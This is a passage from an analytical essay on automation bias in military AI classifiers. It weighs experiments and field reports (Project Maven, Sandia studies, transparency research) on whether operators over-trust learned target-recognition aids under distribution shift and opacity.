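The experiment provides little evidence about the effect of reliability, because the researchers kept the aid's accuracy constant. They could not disclose that accuracy because it matched that of systems in service. The experiment shows that trained people with time to look can be good at telling an aid's right cues from its wrong ones. The participants had up to three hours per session, whereas the Patriot crew that shot down the Tornado had a minute.

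The type of error an aid makes also had less effect on trust than one might expect in a simulated mine hunt with 50 psychology students. Two versions of an automated aid were each wrong on about 30 percent of the images, but one mostly raised false alarms and the other mostly missed mines. Trust in the aid declined equally in both groups. Because both versions had the same overall reliability, the students had no reason to trust one less for being wrong more often, so the result does not show that people are insensitive to an aid's performance, as is sometimes claimed.

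Professionals can also comply far more than the sonar operators did. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI's effects on clinical reasoning, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were right, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. When the suggestion was wrong, the share of correct ratings fell from 79.7 to 19.8 percent among inexperienced radiologists, and from 82.3 to 45.5 percent among very experienced ones.

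An aid that was wrong on 30 percent of cases after its first ten could mislead its users in most of the cases it got wrong. Ten correct answers may have been enough to earn users' trust, or the mammograms may have been hard to judge independently. Either way, acceptance does not depend on long-run reliability alone, and the studies differ too much in people and tasks to fit a single curve of acceptance against reliability.

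### Counting the errors that get through

What a crew ultimately cares about is how many wrong labels become wrong decisions. For N tracks, an error rate e and an acceptance rate for wrong advice a,

errors passed = N × e × a

In another made-up comparison, an older aid mislabels 200 of 1,000 tracks, and its operators accept 40 percent of the wrong labels, or 80. A newer aid mislabels 20 of 1,000, and its operators accept 80 percent of the wrong labels, or 16.

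| | Wrong labels per 1,000 tracks | Acceptance rate | Errors passed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Older aid, familiar conditions | 200 | 40% | 80 |
| Newer aid, familiar conditions | 20 | 80% | 16 |
| Newer aid, changed conditions | 250 | 80% | 200 |

The two aids break even when their products of error rate and acceptance rate are equal:

e_new = e_old × a_old / a_new = 0.20 × 0.40 / 0.80 = 0.10

Operators therefore miss more errors with the newer aid than with the older one once the newer aid mislabels more than 100 tracks in 1,000, which is five times its usual error rate but half the older aid's. At 150 wrong labels in 1,000, the newer aid would still be more accurate, but operators would miss 120 errors with it, compared with 80 with the older aid. A buyer who compared only the accuracy of the two aids would overlook this.

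The third row could result from distribution shift. *Artificial intelligence, bias and clinical safety* describes the medical version, in which a usually reliable system makes a confident mistake and a busy clinician does not question it. It adds that people are least likely to catch errors when the system has generally been reliable, they are doing several tasks at once and they are at the end of a shift. The sonar study gives some reason to doubt that being at the end of a shift matters, at least for trained operators working at their own pace.

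The third row biases the comparison against the newer aid in two ways. It compares the newer aid in changed conditions with the older aid in familiar ones, although the older aid might also deteriorate when conditions change. If the older aid also mislabelled 250 tracks, its operators would accept 100 of the wrong labels at their usual rate. The row also leaves out any learning by the newer aid's operators. They reject about four wrong labels per 1,000 tracks in familiar conditions but would reject 50 in the changed conditions, and many would presumably become suspicious well before the thousandth track. A crew whose first engagement in a new theatre lasts a minute would not have time to become suspicious.

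The comparison also depends on how often conditions change. If a share q of all tracks comes from changed conditions, and the older aid is unaffected, the newer aid passes 16 + 184q errors per 1,000 tracks. This equals the older aid's 80 when q is about 0.35, so the newer aid would do better overall unless more than about a third of the tracks came from conditions it handled badly. But if those tracks all arrived on the first night of a war, the newer aid could pass more errors than the older one that night, even if it did better on average.

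If a track can have only two labels, an operator who rejects a correct label also makes a wrong decision. A more accurate aid produces more correct labels, so operators who distrust it indiscriminately would make more of these wrong decisions. If operators rejected just 5 percent of the newer aid's 980 correct labels, they would make 49 wrong decisions, about three times the 16 errors that they let through.

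### When accepting more errors is reasonable

Checking a reliable aid less can be a sensible use of time. Loft, Bhaskara and colleagues (2023), who studied people assigning unmanned vehicles to missions with an imperfect decision aid, note that it can be a strategy for managing workload. Suppose a check takes 30 seconds and always reveals any error. In the example, an operator would spend two and a half minutes on checks for each error found with the older aid, and 25 minutes with the newer one, during which other tracks would go unwatched.

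A fully rational operator would also accept a larger share of the newer aid's errors after looking at the evidence. Let L be how many times likelier a piece of contrary evidence is when the label is wrong than when it is right. Let C_r be the cost of rejecting a right label and C_w the cost of accepting a wrong one. Overriding the aid is worthwhile when

L > [(1 − e) / e] × (C_r / C_w)

If wrongly accepting a label is as harmful as wrongly overriding it, the operator should override the older aid only when the evidence is more than 4 times as likely if the label is wrong as if it is right. For the newer aid, the threshold is 49 times. Suppose a track labelled hostile is climbing steadily like an airliner, and this is ten times as likely if the label is wrong. The label then has a 71 percent chance of being wrong with the older aid, so the operator should override it, but only a 17 percent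 chance with the newer aid, so the operator should accept it.

Two operators with perfectly calibrated trust would therefore accept wrong advice at different rates. Some of the rise from 40 to 80 percent in the example could be justified, so to show bias, an experimenter also needs to work out how much acceptance the aid's accuracy would warrant.

The answer can change when one error is worse than the other. If shooting down an airliner is ten times as bad as letting an attacker go, the newer aid's threshold falls from 49 to about 5, and the operator should act on the climbing track after all. Crews who accept every hostile label because the aid has a 2 percent error rate are ignoring the difference in harm between the two errors.

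The calculation also requires a current error rate. Once the newer aid starts to mislabel a quarter of its tracks, the same climbing track means a 77 percent chance that the label is wrong, even before the operator weighs the costs. An operator who still assumes a 2 percent error rate will estimate that chance at 17 percent.

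## Whether classifier errors are harder to anticipate, and what they do to trust

A learned classifier's error rate can rise without its labels looking any different on the screen. A common cause is distribution shift, when pictures or radar tracks in the field differ from those in the training set. The third premise of the argument is that people find the resulting errors harder to anticipate than those of written rules. The first premise, that learned classifiers are right more often to begin with, also needs checking against field results.

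### Passing the test and failing in the field

In training, a network comes to depend on any feature that separates the labelled examples, whether or not it has anything to do with the object. Computer scientists call this *shortcut learning*. Suppose 90 percent of the launchers in a training set stand on sand, and 90 percent of the lorries stand on tarmac. A network that used only the ground would label 90 percent of the pictures correctly. It would also score about 90 percent on test pictures held back from the same collection, because the ground matches the label about equally often there. If the enemy moves its launchers onto tarmac and its lorries onto sand, so that the ground matches the label in only 30 percent of pictures, accuracy falls to 30 percent. Real networks combine many features, some related to the object and some accidental, and nobody has a list of which are which.

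In 2026, Russian forces in Ukraine deliberately caused a distribution shift by painting vivid stripes on their trucks. In an illustration with made-up scores, a classifier that Ukrainian engineers have trained on ordinary trucks gives an unpainted truck a confidence score of 0.86 for "lorry", and the operator sees a box around the truck. The stripes disrupt the features the network depends on, and the score drops to 0.48. This is below the display threshold of 0.80, so the operator sees an empty road. If the stripes happened to resemble something in the training pictures of buses, the operator might instead see a box labelled "bus" with a high score.

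Ukraine's engineers can retrain the classifier, but they first need thousands of images of striped vehicles. Todd Humphreys, an engineer at the University of Texas, points out in the Radionavigation Laboratory's *Dazzle Camouflage Confuses AI Drones* (2026) that the Russians can then change the pattern and start the cycle again. Because an enemy can use paint to choose which vehicles the classifier will miss, the classifier's average accuracy can be a poor guide to its accuracy on the vehicles that matter most.

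Written rules depend on conditions too, as the Patriot shootdowns showed. Target-recognition software of the 1980s and 1990s relied on features that engineers had picked by hand, and it was also sensitive to weather, lighting and terrain, according to *Sensing the Threat* (Pierson, 2026). Pierson is a former director for analysis at the US National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency.

An engineer with the Patriot criteria and a planned flight path could have calculated beforehand that the system might classify the British Tornado as a missile. A learned classifier has no criteria to read, so the engineer has to test it on images from the new conditions, and may not have any.

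Americans for Responsible Innovation argues that the performance of learned systems outside their training data "degrades unpredictably and without warning", but this is only partly right. Anyone who knew that a classifier had been trained on desert footage could have expected errors in snow, though not how bad they would be, which vehicles they would affect, or whether the wrong labels would look doubtful. Arthur Holland Michel, a researcher quoted in Brookings' *Understanding the errors introduced by military AI applications*, wants a finer scheme for separating "known unknown" failures from "unknown unknown" ones. The errors in snow are known unknowns, while a network's dependence on some accidental feature of its training images is an unknown unknown until somebody finds it.

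### Published accuracy in the field

Most of the published figures concern Project Maven, which the US Defense Department launched in 2017 to find objects in drone video. It later grew into the Maven Smart System, a targeting platform that all US combatant commands now use. The table gives the main results in familiar and changed conditions.

| Classifier | Familiar conditions | Changed conditions |
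|---|---|---|
| Experimental US Air Force model, reported in 2021 | "Performed well"; no figure given | About 25% right, from a new viewing angle |
| Maven, reported in 2024 | About 60%, against 84% for human analysts | Below 30% in bad weather or poor visibility |
| Maven, moved from Afghanistan to the Philippines, reported in 2026 | About 70% | About 30% |
| Maven in Ukraine in early 2022, reported in 2026 | No figure given | 10–30% before retraining |

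The Air Force result is the most often repeated. *This Air Force Targeting AI Thought It Had a 90% Success Rate*, a Defense One news article, took it from remarks by Major General Daniel Simpson. Engineers first gave the model data from a sensor that viewed a single surface-to-surface missile at an oblique angle, then data from another sensor that looked for several missiles from almost directly above. The model was right "maybe about 25 percent of the time", while its confidence was 90 percent. This illustrates distribution shift well, but it is one general's account of one experimental model. The angle and the number of missiles also changed together, so nobody can tell from the account which change caused the errors.

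The 2024 figures come from a Bloomberg report, and Air Force Times was still citing them in 2026 as the Defense Department's own data. Later information comes mostly from *Project Maven*, a 2026 book by the Bloomberg reporter Katrina Manson. Manson told The Wire China that algorithms that had become good enough in the desert "couldn't recognize anything" in the Philippines, where the objects were different and the background was largely green. In Ukraine, they failed to recognise objects in snow and could not tell a working tank from one that had lost its turret. American teams collected new satellite images and had the contractors retrain the algorithms. Detection scores began to recover, but this took time, and Manson notes that such a delay harms an army most in the opening days of a war.

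All the Maven figures go back to one reporter's work, so their agreement is not independent confirmation. They are also older than their publication dates suggest. The failures in the Philippines and Ukraine date from 2022 or earlier, and computer vision has improved greatly since. The figures are strong evidence that field accuracy can fall sharply when conditions change, but weak evidence of how accurate the best classifiers are today.

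Statements about the present are vaguer. Manson told The Wire China that algorithms for recognising Chinese ships had improved enough to be demonstrated to the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, but that accuracy was still "not where anyone would want it to be". On a vessel with a single camera, a splash of sea spray could interrupt tracking. Manson says in *Inside the Pentagon's AI War Machine* (Bateman and Manson, 2026) that automatic target recognition on the US military's new autonomous drones "has not been successful", partly because algorithms arrived late and were hard to fit to different aircraft. Ihor Matviyuk, director of the Ukrainian drone company Aero Center, told Air Force Times that automatic targeting captured less than half of targets because the enemy camouflages them.

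Pierson takes the opposite view of the technology, calling it "mature" and blaming slow adoption on institutions. They disagree partly because Pierson mainly has in mind detecting changes over wide areas and following objects over time, and accepts that targeting is harder. An intelligence analyst may only need to know that an object is a tank, but an officer choosing a target may need to tell a T-72 from a T-90. Pierson also warns that models trained on a fixed set of images may quickly go out of date as the enemy modifies its equipment.

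The "accuracy" of a system that searches a landscape can mean either the share of real vehicles it finds or the share of its marks that are right. A review of Manson's book, *Point, click, destroy* (2026), reports that long after Maven reached Ukraine it still made ten incorrect detections for every square kilometre it assessed. Suppose that 100 square kilometres contain 50 enemy vehicles and the software finds 60 percent of them. At that rate, it would mark 30 real vehicles and 1,000 false ones, so about 3 percent of its marks would be right. An operator who saw those marks directly would be unlikely to conclude that the aid was nearly always right.

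These figures do not establish the first premise for air defence, because none of them compares a learned classifier with Patriot's or Aegis's rules on the same radar tracks. Maven took over work that people had done by watching video, so the natural comparison is with people. Even that comparison was difficult because, as Manson told The Wire China, the testers had no baseline for human accuracy when they started. The premise is more plausible for pictures, where the older hand-built software was weak, than for tracks, where speed, altitude and IFF replies already provide much of the information.

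### Whether people can guess where a classifier will fail

A person who supervises a classifier will naturally look harder at the cases that seem difficult. This works if those are also the cases the classifier tends to get wrong. Anecdotes from Maven suggest that they often were not. According to *Point, click, destroy*, an analyst in one operation needed 40 seconds to notice a shepherd walking into view before a planned drone strike, and Maven detected the man in less than a second when its team tested it on the same video. But early versions made mistakes no analyst would make, labelling clouds as flying school buses, trees as people and rocks as buildings.

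Different errors by the operator and the classifier are an advantage if the operator judges every object independently. In the 2024 figures, people were wrong on 16 percent of objects and Maven on 40 percent. If their errors are unrelated, both will be wrong on about 6.4 percent of objects (0.16 × 0.40). If Maven is also wrong on every object that people get wrong, that figure rises to 16 percent. But an operator who checks only the objects that look difficult will approve the rocks and trees that Maven has misidentified.

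Geirhos, Meding and Wichmann (2020), in *Beyond accuracy*, measured the overlap for photographs of everyday objects. They counted how often a person and a network were both right or both wrong about the same image, and compared this with the agreement that chance alone would produce:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

The correction matters because two accurate observers will often agree even if their errors are unrelated. At 84 and 60 percent accuracy, chance agreement is 0.84 × 0.60 + 0.16 × 0.40, or about 57 percent. A κ of 0 means no more agreement than chance would produce, and a κ of 1 means the errors fall on exactly the same images. Between people and networks, κ was only a little above 0. Networks agreed with each other much more, so a second network may be a poor check on the first. In a 2021 follow-up, Geirhos and other colleagues found that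 networks trained on far larger image collections had begun to close the gap with people, although a substantial one remained. Military classifiers may differ from both groups because their images and training sets are so different.

Operators might still learn by experience where a classifier fails, and some patterns of error are easier to learn than others. Bansal, Nushi and colleagues (2019), in a paper also called *Beyond Accuracy*, had volunteers decide whether to accept a simulated AI's advice about defective objects on a production line, and controlled which objects the AI got wrong. Volunteers did better when a few features were enough to describe those objects, and when the AI always failed on them rather than sometimes. A simple and consistent pattern lets the user form a rule, such as ignoring the aid in snow. If the aid fails on only some snowy pictures, each correct answer in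 snow is evidence against the rule.

An operator can therefore make fewer errors with a less accurate aid. Suppose one aid mislabels every vehicle standing in snow, which is 10 percent of the total, and no others. Its operator has learned this, judges those vehicles unaided and gets 84 percent of them right, so 1.6 percent of all decisions are wrong. Another aid mislabels only 5 percent of vehicles, but they have nothing visible in common. Its operator cannot pick them out, accepts every label and is wrong 5 percent of the time.

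Retraining a classifier disturbs what its operators have learned about its errors. Bansal and colleagues showed in another 2019 paper, *Updates in Human-AI Teams*, that an update which makes an AI more accurate can make the team worse if the AI starts to fail where users had come to trust it. Pierson complains that military approval processes "freeze models in time" while the enemy adapts. In Ukraine, according to Bateman and Manson, the Americans instead pressed their contractors to retrain algorithms overnight. Users can get to know the errors of a frozen classifier, but it goes out of date. If engineers retrain it every week to keep it current, its users may never know it well. Patriot's rules, by contrast, stay the same until someone edits them, but that stability was of little use to crews who had hardly ever seen the system make a mistake.

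### Visible mistakes and disuse

The main objection to the third premise is that surprising errors do not necessarily lead to overtrust. An operator who sees a cloud labelled as a school bus may stop trusting the classifier.

Madhavan, Wiegmann and Lacson (2006), in *Automation failures on tasks easily performed by operators undermine trust in automated aids*, gave participants a target-detection task with an automated aid. For some participants the aid made mistakes on easy trials, and for others only on difficult ones. Those who saw it fail on easy trials trusted it less, disagreed with it more on the difficult trials, where they needed its help, and performed worse overall. They seem to have reasoned that a machine that fails on easy cases will also fail on hard ones. That inference is sound when judging a human colleague, but not when judging a network whose errors have little to do with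 what people find hard.

Psychologists explain such sharp losses of trust by the *perfect automation schema*, the expectation that machines do not err. Someone who holds it starts with high trust in a machine and loses that trust after a visible mistake, but would forgive a person for the same mistake. In *Measuring Individual Differences in the Perfect Automation Schema*, Merritt and colleagues (2015) used a questionnaire to separate two parts of this schema. All-or-none thinking, the belief that a machine either works or is useless, predicted how far trust fell after an error, but high expectations of automation did not. Crews may therefore react very differently to the same strange label.

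Something similar happened in Somalia, where the Maven team first deployed its algorithms. In Hendrix (2026), *Project Maven and the Age of AI Warfare*, Manson explains that the software assessed each frame of video separately, so its boxes flickered as it detected an object in one frame and lost it in the next. It also marked far too many things. The analysts found the display distracting and quickly stopped using the software. The team then sent someone who understood the analysts' work to sit with them and adjust the display, for example by deciding whether to mark a person with an outline or a blob that might hide a weapon on the shoulder. Opinion began to improve when an algorithm spotted a person hiding in bushes whom no analyst had seen.

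This case supports the objection, since bad and obvious errors quickly led to disuse. It also suggests how disuse can turn into overtrust. Manson says the software remained "extremely shonky" for years after the success in the bushes, so one impressive detection improved its reputation well before its performance justified it. Nobody appears to have measured how often the analysts accepted wrong detections before or after that success. The flicker came from the way the software processed video, so better engineering could remove that warning sign without making the labels more accurate.

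Errors that look normal are the most likely to produce overtrust. Breaking Defense (2025) describes an Air Force experiment in which AI planning aids made subtle errors, such as choosing the wrong kind of sensor for the weather, and comments that these are harder to catch and take more expertise to correct. Although the experiment concerned battle planning, a classifier that mistakes a T-72 for a T-90 makes the same sort of error. Errors can also be invisible to the operator. If a classifier misses a striped truck and draws no box around it, the operator sees no mistake that would prompt distrust.

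Distribution shift can lead operators to trust a classifier too little or too much. If it produces absurd labels, operators will probably reject the aid, including the advice they should take. If it produces plausible labels or none, they will probably carry on as before. The argument holds only if learned classifiers fail mostly in ways that operators overlook, which depends a great deal on whether the errors are misses or false alarms.

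### False alarms, misses and the Sandia experiments

In *Effects of machine learning errors on human decision-making* (2024), Matzen, Gastelum and colleagues at Sandia National Laboratories, a US government research centre, studied this difference in five online experiments. They showed participants 120 cloudy grey images of ten letters each. Participants had to say whether an image contained a T with a perfectly centred crossbar among similar shapes with off-centre crossbars. In four of the experiments, a blue box marked the letter that a machine-learning model had supposedly identified as a T. There was no real model, so the researchers could decide which boxes would be wrong.

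Without boxes, 37 participants gave the right answer for 80 percent of images and found about 74 percent of the Ts. In the second experiment, 208 people saw boxes that were right for 50 to 95 percent of images. Even the least accurate boxes helped. Participants' overall accuracy was 87 percent with those and 97 percent with the most accurate ones.

| Accuracy of the aid | Wrong boxes that participants accepted | Ts missed by the aid that participants also missed |
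|---|---|---|
| 70% | 6% | 34% |
| 80% | 3% | 33% |
| 90% | 11% | 48% |

Participants could see that a box was wrong just by looking inside it, and at low accuracy they nearly always did. They accepted significantly more wrong boxes at 95 percent accuracy than at 50 percent, which supports the premise that people check a reliable aid less. In absolute terms, participants still accepted fewer errors with the better aid. The 70 percent version made 12 false alarms and 12 misses, of which participants accepted about five on average. The 90 percent version made four of each, and participants accepted between two and three.

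The right-hand column includes some misses that overreliance did not cause, because people who search carefully can also fail to find a T. Participants without an aid missed about 26 percent, so the aid may account for only about 8 points of the 34 percent, but about 22 points of the 48 percent. The comparison is rough because the people in the second experiment had a better record of online work than those in the first.

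Response times help distinguish people who did not look from people who looked but missed the error. In the third experiment, with 587 participants, those who accepted a wrong box answered faster than those who rejected it, so they had probably not checked. When the aid had missed a T, right and wrong answers took about equally long, which suggests that many people searched and did not find it. A few individuals accounted for some of the carelessness. When all the errors were false alarms, five participants accepted most or all of them at 70 percent accuracy, and 11 did so at 90 percent. A crew that is slightly too trusting and a crew with one member who never checks can therefore have the same average acceptance rate.

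That experiment also varied the mix of errors, and the number of errors people caught depended on this mix as well as on the aid's reliability. With the 90 percent aid, participants accepted only 11 percent of wrong boxes when two thirds of the errors were false alarms, but 50 percent when two thirds were misses. Frequent visible mistakes seem to have kept people alert. When most errors were false alarms, participants caught more wrong boxes from the 90 percent aid than from the 70 percent one, the reverse of the second experiment. When most errors were misses, they caught fewer errors with the more reliable aid, as expected, finding 26 percent of the missed Ts with the 90 percent aid and 46 percent with the 70 percent aid.

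Visible errors helped in the Sandia task but did harm in Madhavan's experiments, perhaps because participants differed in how well they could check the aid. Sandia participants who distrusted a box could examine the letter to find out whether the box was right, while people who distrusted the aid on Madhavan's difficult trials had only their own poor judgement. An air-defence crew that sees a strange label may be in either position, depending on how much time and other data it has.

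Instructions made some difference, though not always the one the researchers expected. In the fourth experiment, they told one group that images without a T mattered most. This group searched the images without boxes more thoroughly and found 36 to 51 percent of the Ts that the aid had missed, compared with 20 to 30 percent among people told only to classify everything correctly. In the fifth experiment, people who received a general warning about the aid's errors caught both misses and false alarms more often than people who were simply asked to do well. Warning people about one of these kinds of error in particular did not help them catch more errors of that kind.

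When Matzen and colleagues asked participants in the second experiment to estimate the aid's accuracy, more guessed too low (98) than too high (42), and 68 were right. Among users of the 50 percent aid, those who overestimated its accuracy answered correctly 67 percent of the time when the aid was wrong, compared with 85 percent for those who estimated it correctly. Overconfidence in the aid may have made people careless, or they may have overestimated its accuracy because they had missed its mistakes.

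The experiments are a limited guide to combat. Participants received two dollars and had nothing at stake, and the most accurate aids made only a few errors per person. The researchers did not measure trust directly. More importantly for the third premise, they simulated the model so that its errors would not fall on systematically different images, as a real network's errors might. The experiments therefore show what happens when errors are rare or hard to see, but not when they are strange. To test that, researchers would have to show people a real classifier's errors and an equal number of errors from written rules, on the same images, and compare how many of each they accept.

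## Whether opacity increases reliance

Even if nobody can predict which pictures a classifier will get wrong, an operator might still catch individual errors if the console gives some clue to how the classifier reached each label. According to the fourth premise, learned classifiers remove those clues, so operators check less. The premise combines three claims: the operator cannot see the system's reasons, cannot predict where it will fail, and therefore relies on it more.

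### Why opacity could lead to caution or to reliance

People can often predict what a system will do without seeing how it works. A driver may know that an old car stalls on cold mornings without knowing why. Understanding how a system works also doesn't always make it predictable. A crew that knew Patriot's identification rules could not have predicted ghost tracks from them.

Neither kind of ignorance has to increase reliance, because someone who does not know how a machine works, or when it fails, has good reason to be wary of it. Wood (2026), in *AI, Trust, and Teaming*, notes that people may have little reason to trust an opaque system because it will always be partly unpredictable to them. Wood adds that users may take a lack of explanations as an honest sign that they must judge some things for themselves.

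The best argument that opacity increases reliance is that an operator who sees neither the system's reasons nor the raw data can judge a label only by the system's track record, which is good. If a classifier mislabels 5 percent of tracks, and accepting a wrong label is as harmful as overriding a correct one, then overriding is justified only by evidence more than 19 times as likely when the label is wrong as when it is right. A console that shows only the label never provides such evidence, so the sensible policy is to accept every label, including all the wrong ones.

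Suppose the operator also has a display that looks suspicious for 60 percent of the wrong labels and 2 percent of the right ones. A suspicious display is then 30 times as likely when the label is wrong, so the operator should override the label whenever the display looks suspicious. The operator would then accept 40 percent of wrong labels, down from 100 percent.

But by the same arithmetic, opacity can also reduce reliance. If accepting a wrong label were 20 times as harmful as rejecting a right one, the threshold would fall from 19 to 0.95. An operator with bare labels should then reject all of them, while an operator with the extra display could accept those that did not look suspicious, so transparency would increase reliance. Opacity leads a rational operator to treat all labels alike, either accepting or rejecting them depending on the track record and the stakes.

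The argument that opacity increases reliance also assumes that operators can't see the raw data, but often they can. The simulated aid in the Sandia experiments gave no reasons, yet participants in the second experiment rejected most of its wrong boxes because they could look at the letter inside. Clear video similarly lets an operator check a box drawn around a vehicle. An operator who sees only a symbol, as the Patriot crew did in 2003, is much closer to having only the system's label.

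### Handling a machine like a trained dog

Wood accepts that military AI will probably remain opaque and argues that people can work with it anyway, as armed forces already do with dogs. A handler cannot see why a combat assault dog does what it does, but learns from long experience with it when it is likely to misbehave, and decides when to let it off the leash. Wood wants the people who operate opaque AI to think of themselves as handlers and to bear responsibility for what the system does.

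The handler would start working with the system while it was still being trained, studying the data, watching the system's mistakes and trying to trick or break it. In the field, the handler would judge whether conditions were suitable and could refuse to use it. Afterwards, the handler would help technicians find out what went wrong and have a say in any retraining. This is meant to produce a reliable gut feeling, which Wood thinks is valuable when there is no time to read an explanation. An explanation could even do harm by giving handlers a false sense of security and weakening that intuition.

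If the proposal worked, operators could predict failures without seeing reasons, and opacity would matter much less. Wood offers no experiment to show that it would, and the analogy is weakest for automation bias, which arises when trust grows faster than the ability to predict. Wood notes that pet owners often trust their animals more than an animal psychologist would, but concedes in a footnote that owners are not always as good at predicting what the animals will do.

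Wood acknowledges that dogs and classifiers also fail differently. A dog may err out of fear or frenzy, which a handler can learn to recognise. A classifier may err because of bad training data or enemy jamming, with no visible sign on the screen. A fault can also spread through every copy of the software on a network. Going by the experiments of Bansal and colleagues, handlers would struggle to learn irregular patterns of failure and might have to relearn them after an update.

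Soldiers can also become attached to familiar machines. Wood cites a report of a bomb-disposal soldier who ran 164 feet under machine-gun fire to retrieve a damaged robot. Wood worries that soldiers might value machines above their own safety, but attachment could presumably also make a handler slow to believe that a familiar system was wrong.

### Displays that reveal an aid's calculations

Researchers can also test the premise by making an aid more transparent and seeing whether people accept fewer of its errors. Wickens describes transparency as one of the great successes of research on people and automation. In a review of 15 studies, 12 found that transparency reduced the harm from automation failures, and none found that it increased it.

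That is encouraging, but Wickens defines transparency broadly, to include teaching people beforehand how an aid works and fails, explaining its individual decisions, stating its confidence and showing the raw data. The count does not show which of these helped. A failure can also do less harm because people recover from it faster, even if they accept the wrong advice just as often.

A later meta-analysis by Sargent, Walters and Wickens found that transparency improved the combined accuracy of people and automation. Transparency also made people depend on the automation more, according to *Transparent systems, opaque results* (Pharmer, Wickens and Clegg, 2025). If revealing how an aid works increases dependence, hiding it should reduce dependence, contrary to the premise. However, people who follow a good aid more often will usually become more accurate even if they get no better at spotting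 its errors, so how often they accept wrong advice is a better test.

In *Transparent Automated Advice to Mitigate the Impact of Variation in Automation Reliability*, Gegoff, Tatasciore and colleagues (2023) measured how often people rejected wrong advice. They had 193 people, mostly students, choose between two uninhabited vehicles for each of 120 missions. Software recommended one based on travel time, fuel use and how easily an enemy could discover the vehicle, adjusted for hazards such as thunderstorms. Everyone saw the software's final scores and a map of the hazards. Half the participants also saw a chart showing which hazards the software had counted and how much it had added or subtracted for each. If the software had overlooked a storm on a vehicle's route, the storm's symbol was missing from the chart, so participants could find the error by comparing the chart with the map.

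With software that was 65 percent reliable, the fuller display helped people accept good advice they would otherwise have rejected. It did not help them reject bad advice from software that was 90 percent reliable. They rejected 65 percent of the wrong recommendations with the fuller display and 67 percent with the plainer one. People also made correct decisions faster with the fuller display, averaging 13.5 seconds instead of 18 across both levels of reliability. The researchers suspect that people did not examine the extra information closely when the software was usually right, but could not confirm this because they did not track eye movements.

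The result also shows that people can check an aid less carefully when it has a good track record, even if it is not opaque. With the fuller display, people rejected 76 percent of wrong recommendations from the less reliable software and 65 percent from the more reliable software. Reliability made no significant difference with the plainer display.

Tatasciore, Strickland and Loft (2024), in *Transparency improves the accuracy of automation use*, found much the same with 131 students and software that was 75 percent reliable. When the software showed its calculations, participants accepted 91 percent of its correct recommendations, up from about 86 percent, and rejected 73 percent of the wrong ones, up from 72 percent. Transparency made them more willing to agree, and nearly all of the benefit came from accepting more good advice. The paper also cites a 2021 experiment by Bhaskara and colleagues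 in which transparency made people worse at rejecting wrong advice, so this harm does sometimes occur, although it was absent from Wickens's 15 studies.

These experiments do not test the premise in the situation where it is most likely to hold. Even the plainest display left the map on the screen, so participants never had to judge the software by its track record alone.

### Reasons that make wrong advice more convincing

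Written criteria, such as Patriot's, let an operator learn in advance which factors a system uses. The first experiment by Pharmer and colleagues comes closest to testing this. They asked 72 students to steer a ship to avoid a collision with the help of an aid, and told them beforehand which factors the aid used. One factor was a navigation rule that favours turning right to pass behind the other ship.

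The students accepted 68 percent of the aid's wrong recommendations, compared with 85 percent in an earlier study with an aid that ignored the rule. They also followed correct advice to break the rule more often, 61 percent of the time instead of 48 percent. This supports the premise, since people who knew the criteria seem to have relied on the aid more selectively. But the researchers had changed the aid as well as the instructions, and the two groups came from different studies.

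In the second experiment, 56 students used a similar aid, and half of them also saw its confidence in each recommendation. Those who saw it complied with 60.6 percent of the wrong advice, and those who did not complied with 51.3 percent, a difference that was not statistically significant (p = 0.27). The published standard errors imply that the 95 percent confidence interval for the effect of transparency on compliance runs from a decrease of about 8 percentage points to an increase of about 26. The experiment therefore does not show that transparency increased compliance, but it does not rule out a large increase. It also provides little evidence about the effect of showing users the aid's reasons, because both groups already knew which factors the aid considered.

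Patton, Wickens and colleagues (2023), in *Supporting detection of hostile intentions*, used a task closer to air defence, on a screen with some features of an Aegis display. Their 126 participants moved a ship and tried to identify which of six other ships was hunting or shadowing it. Software highlighted the most likely suspect. It also gave half the participants a one-sentence justification, for example that the ship had shadowed them on 13 of the last 15 moves.

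Participants who saw the sentence rated their trust in the aid at 5.49 out of 7, compared with 5.03 for those who didn't. They also followed 74 percent of its wrong recommendations, compared with 68 percent, but that difference could easily be due to chance. The sentence could be true and still point to the wrong ship, because an innocent ship on patrol sometimes moved in parallel by coincidence. To check the count, participants would have had to remember the ship's last 15 moves.

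A larger experiment found a clearer effect. Mishra, Holstein and colleagues (2026), in *When Modalities (Dis)Agree*, had 240 people judge the prices of used cars with advice from an AI that combined photographs with technical specifications. Some participants also saw the AI's separate conclusions from the photographs and the specifications, and some read a written explanation. The researchers arranged for the AI to be right 75 percent of the time whether or not its two assessments agreed, so participants could not use agreement to tell whether the advice was correct.

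Participants still treated agreement between the assessments as proof. They followed the advice more when they saw that the assessments agreed, but seeing a disagreement did not change their decisions. The written explanations also made people follow the advice more, whether it was right or wrong. This improved their accuracy, presumably because the advice was right three times out of four. Researchers who measured only accuracy could therefore mistake persuasion for understanding. A crew that saw its radar and camera classifiers agree might be just as easily convinced, even if both were wrong for the same reason.

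*AI Knows Best?* (2025), a study of decisions about tutoring, found that wrong AI suggestions misled people whether they came as labels alone, with written reasoning or with highlighted passages. When the AI was wrong and showed only a label, professional tutors were wrong 66 percent of the time and people from an online panel 76 percent. With written reasoning alone, the two groups no longer differed significantly. The reasoning may have reduced the tutors' advantage, but the lack of a significant difference is weak evidence of that.

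Romeo and Conti (2025), in *Exploring automation bias in human–AI collaboration*, reviewed 35 studies with 19,774 participants. They conclude that explanations may make a system more acceptable to users but often fail to improve decisions or reduce automation bias. In one of the studies, Rezazade Mehrizi and colleagues gave radiologists heatmaps, coloured overlays marking the parts of a mammogram that most influenced the AI. The heatmaps improved accuracy when the AI was right but tended to promote over-diagnosis when it was wrong, probably because the radiologists concentrated on the marked areas and neglected others. Overall, however, the groups did not differ significantly.

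Making explanations shorter or longer does not seem to solve the problem. In the studies that Romeo and Conti describe, very simple explanations were especially misleading when the AI was wrong, while complex ones gave people too much to process. Many of these studies concern medicine, where experts usually have more time to decide than an air-defence crew does.

The evidence that explanations persuade people is sometimes weaker than summaries of it suggest. Stein (2026), in *AI-Assisted Safety Assessment*, describes a study in which clinicians' diagnostic accuracy was 9.1 points below normal when they used a biased AI that explained itself, and concludes that the explanation "persuaded rather than exposed the error". The figure shows that explanations did not undo the damage. Showing that they persuaded anyone would require a comparison with the clinicians' accuracy when the same biased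 AI gave no explanations.

### Checking an answer and arguing for it

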